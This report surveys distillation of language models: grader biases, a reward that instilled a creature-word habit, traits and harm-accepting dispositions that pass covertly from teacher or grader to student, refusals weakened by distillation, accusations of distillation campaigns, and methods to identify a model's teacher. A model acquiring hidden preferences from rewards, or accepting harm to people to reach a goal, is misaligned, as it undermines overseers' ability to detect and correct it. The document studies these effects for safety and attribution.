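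OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. This was too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction was in code OpenAI published on GitHub days before it explained the cause. Outsiders could see the habit and the stopgap, but they had no way to find the reward that caused the habit.

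### If the grader had belonged to a competitor

OpenAI could trace the habit because it had all the records it needed: user traffic sorted by personality, the rewards and the answers they applied to, samples from successive training stages, the fine-tuning data and the version history. It did not say whether a grader model or some other program computed the Nerdy reward.

Suppose a downstream developer had used a competitor's model as its grader, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. The developer would still have its student's answers, and the scores if it had saved them. It could repeat the comparison Codex made and learn that the grader favoured goblins. It could also send the grader pairs of answers that differed only in whether they mentioned a goblin, if the competitor still offered the same version of the model.

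The developer could not find out why the grader favoured goblins or whether the competitor already knew. It also might not know whether the competitor had updated the grader during the student's training. The competitor could investigate, but it would probably never see the student's answers and would have no reason to look. A developer that had kept only average scores could not make even the first comparison.

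### Which answers graders favour

Graders from different companies reward different styles. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested graders on pairs of answers in which one was longer but no better. Llama and two other graders preferred the longer answer, Claude preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models, which developers train specifically to score answers, have similar biases towards lists, jargon and vague claims.

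Graders can also favour students that learned from them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. The large models then compared the students' answers to new questions. The study's bias score measures how much more often a grader picks its own student than the two graders in a pair do on average. If GPT-4o picks its student's answers in 60% of comparisons and Gemini picks that student's answers in 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this excess for the two students in the pair. It was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

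The bias was weaker when the grader was only related to the model that had written the training data, at 8.9% for graders from the same series and 2.8% for more distant relatives. The graders did little better than chance at recognising answers from their own student models, so they were probably responding to style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

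Li and colleagues tested whether a grader favors its student only because the student has learned to meet sound standards. They used comparisons that people had already judged. GPT-4 wrongly preferred answers from models trained on its family's output more often than it wrongly rejected them, with a gap of 17.8 percentage points. A downstream developer that uses related models for training and testing may therefore overrate its student and overlook the style the student inherited.

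Evidence that graders favour their own answers is less consistent. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every grader ranked its own medical answers higher than outside graders did, and removing the marking scheme did not weaken the effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten graders without telling them who had written the text. Their average preference for their own text disappeared when the analysis excluded two graders that were poor at telling good work from bad. But all ten gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama graders slightly favoured their own families, while a Qwen grader was slightly harder on its own.

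### What students learn from the scores

A grader's bias matters more if the student model learns it. In *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from the one above), Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen student on medical questions with the same marking scheme, changing only the grader. Before training, 4.2% of the student's answers reached the 4,000-character limit. After training, this rose to 16.3% with a Gemini grader, 42.9% with GPT-4o-mini, 76.4% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97.0% with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The differences reflect what each grader rewarded, which may differ from how the grader itself writes.

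This flaw was easy to correct. A length penalty during training cut the GPT-4o-mini figure to 0.2%, and the student's score on a medical benchmark rose slightly. But developers have to notice a flaw before they can penalise it, and scores from a grader that rewards long answers will not reveal this one.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a similar effect from a grader that the developers had trained themselves. Before training against the grader, their model answered some questions with just the relevant words. Afterwards, it put those words in a sentence, and in tasks that crossed languages it sometimes lost the answer altogether.

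Scores can also carry a preference unrelated to the answers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased grader could pass a trait to a neutral student just by marking which of two answers was better. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave graders a favourite animal and had students write lists of numbers or invented syllables, using the probability the grader assigned to each list as the reward. When student and grader shared a base model, the student's preference shifted towards the grader's animal in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, and the animals students named in their answers changed in only two settings. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which graders with different favourites disagreed, the transfer stopped.

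Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the grader came from another model family. A developer that uses a competitor's grader therefore has clearer reason to expect its model to pick up a visible habit, such as long answers, than a hidden preference for an animal.

### Refusals before and after distillation

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and critics of distillation often claim that students lose these safeguards. This claim could mean that a student never learns the teacher's refusals, or that distillation weakens refusals the student already had. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested the second possibility. They distilled three small chat models on harmless instructions, each from a larger model in its own family. They also fine-tuned copies of the small models on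 the answers already in the dataset, without a teacher. The table shows how often the students complied with harmful requests in two standard tests.

| Student | Test | Before training | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
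| Qwen | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

All three students became more compliant. But in half the rows, fine-tuning without a teacher did slightly more damage than distillation, so much of the loss comes from further training on harmless data, regardless of who wrote it.

The format of the training data mattered too. The figures above come from training in the usual chat format, which marks who is speaking. With plain text, the distilled Qwen model stayed at 17.8% on HarmBench, though Llama still rose to 29.8%. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format. But the combination of teacher and student formats seems to matter more, because Llama's rate was only 13.4% when the student alone used the chat format and 11.4% when the teacher alone did.

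Tests of released models also give mixed results. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models before and after distillation from DeepSeek. On one set of risky questions, the models refused 26% to 33% of the time before distillation and 20% to 28% after. On another, the lowest refusal rate rose from 72% to 81% and the highest barely changed.

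In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models. The distilled models gave stereotyped answers more often (10.5% versus 4.9%) and refused more harmless ethical questions (32% versus 0.5%). Toxicity hardly changed. After examples that encouraged disclosure, the distilled models leaked personal details less often (49.7% versus 96.5%). The researchers did not test the teacher models, so these changes may not be inherited from them.

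### When safeguards pass to the student

Models refuse only certain requests, which may explain why students often fail to learn refusals. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse requests containing certain trigger words, which they did at least 99% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary answers refused such requests only about 1% of the time, while students trained on the token probabilities for similar text refused 57.5% of the time on average. Knowledge transferred more easily than refusals did, as text from teachers trained on a science benchmark raised the students' average score on it from 26.3% to 31.1%, even though the text was about other topics. A downstream developer that buys answers about mathematics or code may likewise gain the teacher's skill without seeing its refusals.

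Deliberately including refusals in the training data does not always make a student model safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that students trained on a teacher's safe answers became easier to manipulate. With only simple refusals, two of three students became safer than before distillation, but all three got worse at mathematics. A reasoning trace can also contain risky thinking even when the final answer is safe. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), removing every trace with a risky pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data.

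Other experiments succeeded in making models safer. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a distilled DeepSeek model gained 25.3% in safety from training on a Qwen model's data, but its reasoning again got worse. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, and its students learned to be cautious without the excessive refusals. In *EOPSA* (2026), students eventually became safer than their teacher.

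A teacher model's tendency to avoid or risk harm can also pass to students through text unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one copy of a Qwen model to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. Both then answered science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They trained students with different base models on one set or the other, then tested them on workplace decisions in which reaching a goal could hurt someone. An IBM Granite model avoided harm in 51.5% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the other. For a smaller Qwen model, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%.

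Students of the two kinds of teacher showed no consistent difference on tests of harmful requests, so a developer that tested only for refusals could miss the change. Further safety training made the Granite students more cautious but did not remove the teacher's influence. After this training, the student of the risk-accepting teacher avoided harm in 65.5% of cases, compared with 72.5% for a student of the original Qwen model. The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, and their Granite students showed almost none.

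Tang and Yen found a similar effect with on-policy distillation. The Granite student avoided harm in 42.5% of cases when trained on the cautious teacher's scores and in 33.4% when trained on the other teacher's. A grader from another family can therefore change a student's behaviour, even though Kim and Choi detected no such transfer with animals. Tang and Yen's experiment doesn't show what happens when a competitor returns only a score for each answer.

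### Errors, biases and repair

A student model may pick up its teacher's mistakes more readily than the corrections made to the teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passed on a disproportionate share of the teacher's wrong answers, especially when training relied heavily on the teacher. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) examined eight methods for making models rely less on misleading patterns in data, and found that students often relied on those patterns more than their teachers did. An upstream developer's tests of a corrected teacher are therefore weak evidence that its students are free of the same bias.

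A downstream developer can sometimes repair a student without knowing where the flaw came from. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, adjusted distilled models using pairs of good and bad answers. They did not have the original distillation data, so they used substitute text to keep the models' other behaviour stable. For small students of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, their measures of ethical judgement and truthfulness improved by 5% to 9% and 2% to 5% respectively, with little loss of general ability. Such a repair fixes only one model, so if the developer keeps using the grader or the data that caused the flaw, its next model may have the same flaw.

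## What provider logs and testimony show

Anyone who wants to hold another company responsible for a student model's flaw has to show that the student learned from a particular teacher. Most of the public evidence comes from provider logs, the records an upstream developer keeps of accounts, requests and responses. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI complained of distillation they had observed on their services, and US government agencies later made accusations too.

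An accusation of this kind can contain four separate claims:

1. An account made the requests. Provider logs record this directly.
2. A named company controlled the account. The upstream developer has to infer this from payment details, network addresses and similar traces.
3. The outputs entered training. This happens on the downstream developer's own computers, which the logs do not cover.
4. The outputs changed the released model. The best proof would be a comparison with the same model trained without them.

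A company may collect answers from another developer's model and never train on them, or train on them and gain nothing. It may also train on answers it bought from someone else, without ever controlling the accounts used to collect them.

### The February 2026 reports

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind the 16 million exchanges (requests and their responses) with Claude that it reported in February. It accused three Chinese companies, attributing over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, whose share was less than 1% of the total.

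MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, and to produce versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass censorship. It also had Claude score answers against lists of criteria, in effect using it as a grader for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic explained why it named each company. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used data attached to the requests to trace them to specific researchers. Similar data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax partly because the timing of the campaign matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that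 model within 24 hours.

A link to named researchers is strong evidence of who controlled an account. Timing is weaker evidence, because many customers switch to a new model on its first day. Anthropic published none of the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check either kind of evidence. Anthropic also had to separate the companies' requests from other people's. Many came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the companies it accused and used the findings to argue for export controls on chips.

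The logs are weaker evidence of training. Anthropic inferred the purpose from how hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts, all aimed at one narrow skill. This suggests automated collection, and training is the most likely reason for it.

Google and OpenAI published less detail that month. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google described a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. It blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, without naming any in that account. OpenAI named DeepSeek in a memo to the US Congress. Just Security quotes the memo as saying that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs of US models "for distillation" and developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

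### Larger campaigns later in the year

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). It made the accusation in a letter to US senators (ThreatCluster, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date*, 2026). The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop put the campaign at 28.8 million exchanges from 25,000 accounts.

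Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes much larger campaigns by seven Chinese companies. At the end of that month, OpenAI published a report on a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) gives the figures.

| Reported by | Accused company | Period in 2026 | Scale |
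|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in June, via CyberScoop | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million exchanges |
| Anthropic in September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million exchanges |
| Anthropic in September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million exchanges |
| Anthropic in September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million exchanges |
| Anthropic in September | Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
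| Anthropic in September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 exchanges |
| OpenAI in September, via Johnson | Moonshot, for part of the activity | July | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users in two days; 15,000 users in all |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic's September report gives no count for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it could train on Claude's outputs without sending Claude any requests. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Anthropic inferred that MiniMax created it to harvest the conversations.

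The totals count exchanges rather than training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's replies as their own models' work. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. The totals therefore mix training material with ordinary customer service. The exchanges also include private information, such as names, company documents and working passwords, from customers who probably did not know that Anthropic was receiving it.

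This forwarding makes outside tests of these models less reliable. A researcher who sent questions to Moonshot's Kimi model during that period may have received answers from Claude itself, so a resemblance to Claude in those answers doesn't show that Kimi learned from it. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem.

OpenAI's attribution is weaker than Anthropic's. OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons". On training, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the activity only "consistent with" adversarial distillation. Anthropic's account of Moonshot extracting hidden reasoning from Claude in a similar way lends OpenAI's accusation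 some support. But the US companies exchange intelligence about these campaigns, so the two accusations may not be fully independent.

OpenAI returned to the subject in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OpenAI now bans thousands of linked accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. These figures do not show how many of the accounts belonged to AI developers or how many bans were mistaken.

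### Evidence that outputs reached training

Besides describing requests and accounts, Anthropic said in its September report that Alibaba had turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data and used it to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic did not explain how it knew what Alibaba had done with the data, but its logs may contain evidence of training, because some of the accused companies also used Claude as a programming assistant. Alibaba used it to help build the systems in which it trains models. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software, then start and monitor the training runs. A provider's record of that work would include part of the downstream developer's training process, so it would be far better evidence than a pattern of prompts.

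Even so, it would not show how much the outputs changed the released model. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. OpenAI ran a more specific experiment, which 新智元 describes. OpenAI trained two copies of the same base model, one on a teacher model's exact reasoning traces and the other on the summaries and final answers that users normally see. The copy trained on the full traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Both findings make it plausible that Qwen benefited, but neither company tested Qwen against a version trained without Claude's outputs. Anthropic also says its safeguards do not transfer to distilled models, but the experimental results on refusals are too mixed to justify so definite a claim.

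The most direct public evidence of training is Elon Musk's admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models "to some extent". *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (Semafor, 2026) reports that he made it on 30 April 2026, when OpenAI's lawyers questioned him in his lawsuit against the company. The admission is strong evidence that training took place, because it came from the head of the downstream developer, went against his own interest and did not depend on tracing accounts. It provides almost no evidence of the training's effect, since Semafor reports no quantity, dates or particular xAI model, and "to some extent" could mean a few thousand test examples or a major part of a model's training.

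### The US agencies' advisory

The US government's accusations became more specific over the year. In an April memo to agency heads, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, blamed "mostly China-based actors" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

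On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. For several companies, they named both the teacher models and the student. However, the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot include no logs or training records, so readers have to take those findings on trust.

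Anthropic's public account gives little support to the agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Two days after the agencies made that claim, Anthropic reported that only one of its distillation cases had involved a Fable-class model. The attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which abandoned it, while the great majority of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to the less powerful Opus models. The agencies may have had other evidence. Their list for Moonshot also raises doubt because it includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that can be used without a fraudulent account.

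Grok's inclusion on the list makes origin harder to trace because its developer, xAI, has distilled OpenAI's models. If the listed version of Grok had learned from those models, a Chinese developer that trained a model on Grok's outputs could have passed on something from OpenAI's models without querying them.

### Do the advisory's dates fit?

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At most three of the 12 were available by then: GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini" (probably GPT-4o mini).

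Later DeepSeek versions explain part of the mismatch. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Gemini 2.5 previews in the spring, and Claude Sonnet 4 in May, so DeepSeek could have used them for one or more of those updates.

But three of the listed teachers came out after mid-2025: OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. DeepSeek could not have distilled them through public services in the period the agencies give, or used them for the R1 update in May. Only the later V3 versions came out late enough to have learned from them, and probably only the December version could have learned from Sonnet 4.5. The agencies may have merged findings from different periods under one date range. Either way, the list is poor evidence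 about the original R1.

The agencies' argument about cost has the same problem. They call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But that figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, and at least nine of the 12 teachers did not exist when DeepSeek released that model.

### Was distillation the core of DeepSeek's development?

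The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the six companies' development, not a supplement to it. Sokhansanj has pointed out that DeepSeek's share of Anthropic's February count was small. If exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, 150,000 of them would total 750 million tokens, or about 0.005% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's main stage of training.

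This comparison understates what 150,000 exchanges can do, because developers use such data mainly in the later stages of training, which need far less of it. Alpaca learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples. Anthropic also counted only the requests to Claude that it detected. But Anthropic gave no dates for the exchanges, so some or all may have come after the original V3 and R1.

At the rate Anthropic reported for July 2026, DeepSeek was exceeding its entire February total about every four hours. Sokhansanj's point still holds against the claim that distilling Claude was the core of V3 and R1, but DeepSeek's newer models may have depended on distillation much more. The agencies' broader claim remains unproven for either period. A large volume of requests shows effort, but only DeepSeek's training records, or a version of its model trained without the US outputs, could show how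 much those outputs contributed.

The table sets out how far each source's published evidence goes on the four claims.

| Source | Account made requests | Named company controlled it | Outputs entered training | Outputs changed the released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Counts from logs | Three companies, with grounds in outline | Inferred from the prompts | Not shown |
| Google, via The Decoder | One count | No company named | Alleged | Not shown |
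| OpenAI's memo, via Just Security | Described without a count | DeepSeek employees | Alleged as the purpose | Not shown |
| Anthropic, September | Counts from logs | Seven companies | Stated, with some detail | Stated for three Qwen models, without a test |
| OpenAI, September | Counts from logs | Moonshot for part, without published evidence | Inferred | Not shown |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Stated | Six companies | Stated | Stated, without a test |
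| Musk, via Semafor | Implied | His own company | Admitted | Not addressed |

### Replies from China and the accused companies

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless, said that AI companies everywhere use distillation, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson also accused Washington of double standards, because some US companies have disclosed that they distilled Chinese models on a large scale. Xinhua's longer Chinese version, *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), adds a complaint that US companies abuse their market position by writing broad regional restrictions into their user agreements.

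In this reply, the ministry mostly addresses whether distillation is wrong rather than whether these companies did it, and it does not discuss particular accounts, counts or models. Its charge of double standards is somewhat persuasive after Musk's testimony. The charge is less convincing as an answer to the allegations of fraud, because a US company does not need false identities to distil an open-weight Chinese model.

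The companies themselves have given reporters little in response to the accusations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop before its July article appeared. A company may have legal reasons for staying silent, and its silence does not confirm an accusation. But these companies hold the training records, which could support a denial far better than the ministry's general statement.

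## Tests and watermarks that identify a model's teacher

Companies rarely show outsiders their training records, but anyone can query a released model, so researchers have looked for signs of the teacher in the student model. Some tests work on any model, while others work only if the teacher's developer watermarked its model's text in advance.

### Models that give the wrong name

The weakest sign of a model's teacher is output that identifies the model as another company's assistant. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, once produced a response that appeared to name OpenAI as the model's developer and directed a user to OpenAI's developer pages. iFlytek denied copying ChatGPT and blamed public training data that contained OpenAI links.

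That explanation is plausible. A language model's only information about its maker comes from its training data. The web now contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, so a model trained on web text may continue "I am" with the name that appears most often in that text. When users asked Google's Gemini-Pro in Chinese what it was, it answered that it was Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Chinese web text could easily have caused this too.

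Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. The outputs of these seven were quite different from those of the models they named, so the researchers attributed the errors to hallucination rather than copying. This is good evidence that none of the seven was another company's model under a new label. It is weaker evidence against distillation, because a student trained on a few thousand of ChatGPT's answers could still write differently from ChatGPT on most subjects.

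More recent models still misidentify themselves. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 models with questions hidden in puzzles, stories and pictures. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74% and Kimi-K2.5 in 61%. Anthropic has accused the developers of all three of distilling Claude, but a low rate doesn't rule out distillation. The rate fell to 11% in Kimi-K2.6 and 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus, although Anthropic says Alibaba trained Qwen 3.6 on Claude's reasoning as well. Grok-4.1-fast scored close to zero, although xAI has distilled OpenAI's models. Krishna and Jain suggest developers may have trained the newer versions more firmly on their own identity. If so, the rate mostly reflects how well a developer taught the model its name.

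### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A student trained on a teacher's text should give that text a higher probability than it did before. The probability alone is misleading, though, because some teachers write plain, predictable text that almost any model finds likely. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, solved this by comparing the student with a reference model, usually an earlier version from the same family. Their method has four steps:

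1. Collect a few hundred prompts. They need not be the ones the downstream developer used.
2. Send the prompts to every candidate teacher and save the replies.
3. Calculate how improbable each reply is, on average per token, under the student and under the reference model.
4. Subtract one figure from the other, average the differences for each candidate, and rank the candidates.

For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, the average improbability under a model $M$ is

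$$\ell_M(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log p_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and the candidate's score on that prompt is

$$\ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

where $R$ is the reference model and $S$ is the student. Suppose candidate A's replies score 1.3 under the reference and 0.9 under the student, while candidate B's plainer replies score 0.8 and 0.7. The student finds B's text more probable, but A's text has gained 0.4 since the earlier version and B's only 0.1. A is therefore the likelier teacher.

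The researchers trained 19 small students, each on one of three teachers, and gave the test four candidate teachers. The test ranked the right teacher first for all 19. Without the reference model, raw probability never identified the right teacher when it was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. The method also worked, with ten candidates, on seven public models whose developers had trained them on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In one set of students, the signal appeared after only 32 training examples.

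These results depend on the tester having the probabilities that the student gives to text it did not write, which in practice usually means having the student's weights. They also depend on a suitable reference model. When the researchers tested a Llama student of GPT-OSS-120B against a reference without chatbot training, accuracy fell from 100% to zero.

Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. The seven public students had trained on DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning traces, but the test never identified R1 as their teacher when the researchers compared only its final answers. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' raw reasoning, so outsiders may be unable to run a reliable test for those teachers. The companies could run it themselves, but everyone would have to trust the accuser's result.

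The experiments also covered only students whose last stage of training was fine-tuning on one teacher's text, and none that had learned from a grader's scores.

### When the teacher is not on the list

A ranking always puts some candidate first, even if the student learned from none of them. Rawat and colleagues therefore accept the top candidate only if it leads the runner-up by a wide enough margin, but that margin is hard to choose. They set the threshold on some students and tested it on others. When both groups had the same teachers, the test correctly identified the teacher of 13 of the 19 students, and it produced no false identifications when the researchers took the true teacher off the list. When the teacher had not been used to set the threshold, the test produced false identifications for 5 of the 19. The strength of the signal varies widely between teachers. Llama's answers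 had no reasoning traces, and its signal was so faint that the test confirmed only one of its seven students.

The researchers also applied the ranking to models of uncertain origin. When they compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B with its preview version, DeepSeek-R1 ranked clearly above the other candidates. The dates fit, since DeepSeek released R1 between Alibaba's releases of the preview in November 2024 and the final model in March 2025.

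The evidence about DeepSeek-R1's teacher is less clear. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview both ranked near the top among the candidates. A second test, which checked for the unusual characters that o1 tends to use, found a gap of 0.94 in DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 in students that the researchers had deliberately trained on o1. Because R1's gap is more than ten times as large, the result suggests that something else contributes, perhaps the reference model, which was much older and smaller than R1. Rawat and colleagues call these findings preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

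### Attribution from text alone

Often no earlier version of the student is available, or the developer has trained the student further since distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT, a method that needs only text from the student and the candidate teachers.

SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech and counts each sequence of three to five labels. "First, we find the total" and "Next, they count the boxes" have the same pattern, although they share only the word "the". SCOUT averages these counts over many prompts to build a profile of each candidate's sentence patterns. It then discards the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates, since they do little to tell the candidates apart.

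The next step is to measure how far the student's answers are from each profile. A candidate with an ordinary style will be close to almost everyone, so SCOUT checks whether the student is closer than the other candidates are:

$$Z(S,T)=\frac{1}{\sigma(T)}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\delta_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)\big]$$

Here $\delta_i(S,T)$ is the distance between the student's answer to prompt $i$ and candidate $T$'s profile, $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance for the other candidates' answers to that prompt, and $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest $Z$ is the most likely teacher. If the runner-up's $Z$ is almost as low, SCOUT does not identify a teacher.

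Jang and colleagues tested 12 public models that other groups had developed from two students of DeepSeek-R1, mostly through reinforcement learning. SCOUT identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all 12 on two sets of mathematics prompts and two sets of ordinary conversation. It did not identify DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of the two base models that existed before distillation. The reference-based method did equally well on mathematics when it had the right earlier version, but it identified the teacher for none of the 12 models on one conversation set and four on the other. When the reference was a version that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, the method succeeded for no more than three models on any set, because the comparison cancelled out most of the teacher's influence.

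In that test, all 12 models had the same teacher, and SCOUT had to name a candidate. In separate experiments, the researchers allowed it to name none. It identified the teacher of 18 out of 19 student models trained on mathematics and 15 out of 19 trained on conversation. When the true teacher was missing from the list of candidates, it never named a wrong one.

SCOUT was much less able to identify the exact teacher when the list of candidates included several models from the same family. Further fine-tuning could also hide the original teacher completely, so Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher does not show that the developer never used it.

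### Calibrated tests with shadow models

An upstream developer may already suspect one company and want to know how likely a false accusation is. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, estimated this by training models whose history they knew, called shadow models. They trained 50 on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, all from the same base model. For each question, they then calculated how much better the suspect's behaviour fitted the first group than the second, and added up the results to get a total, $\Lambda$. The p-value is

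$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of independent shadow models with } \Lambda \ge \Lambda_{\text{suspect}}}{M+1}$$

where $M$ is the number of independent shadow models. It estimates how often a model that had not learned from the teacher would look at least as much like a student as the suspect does.

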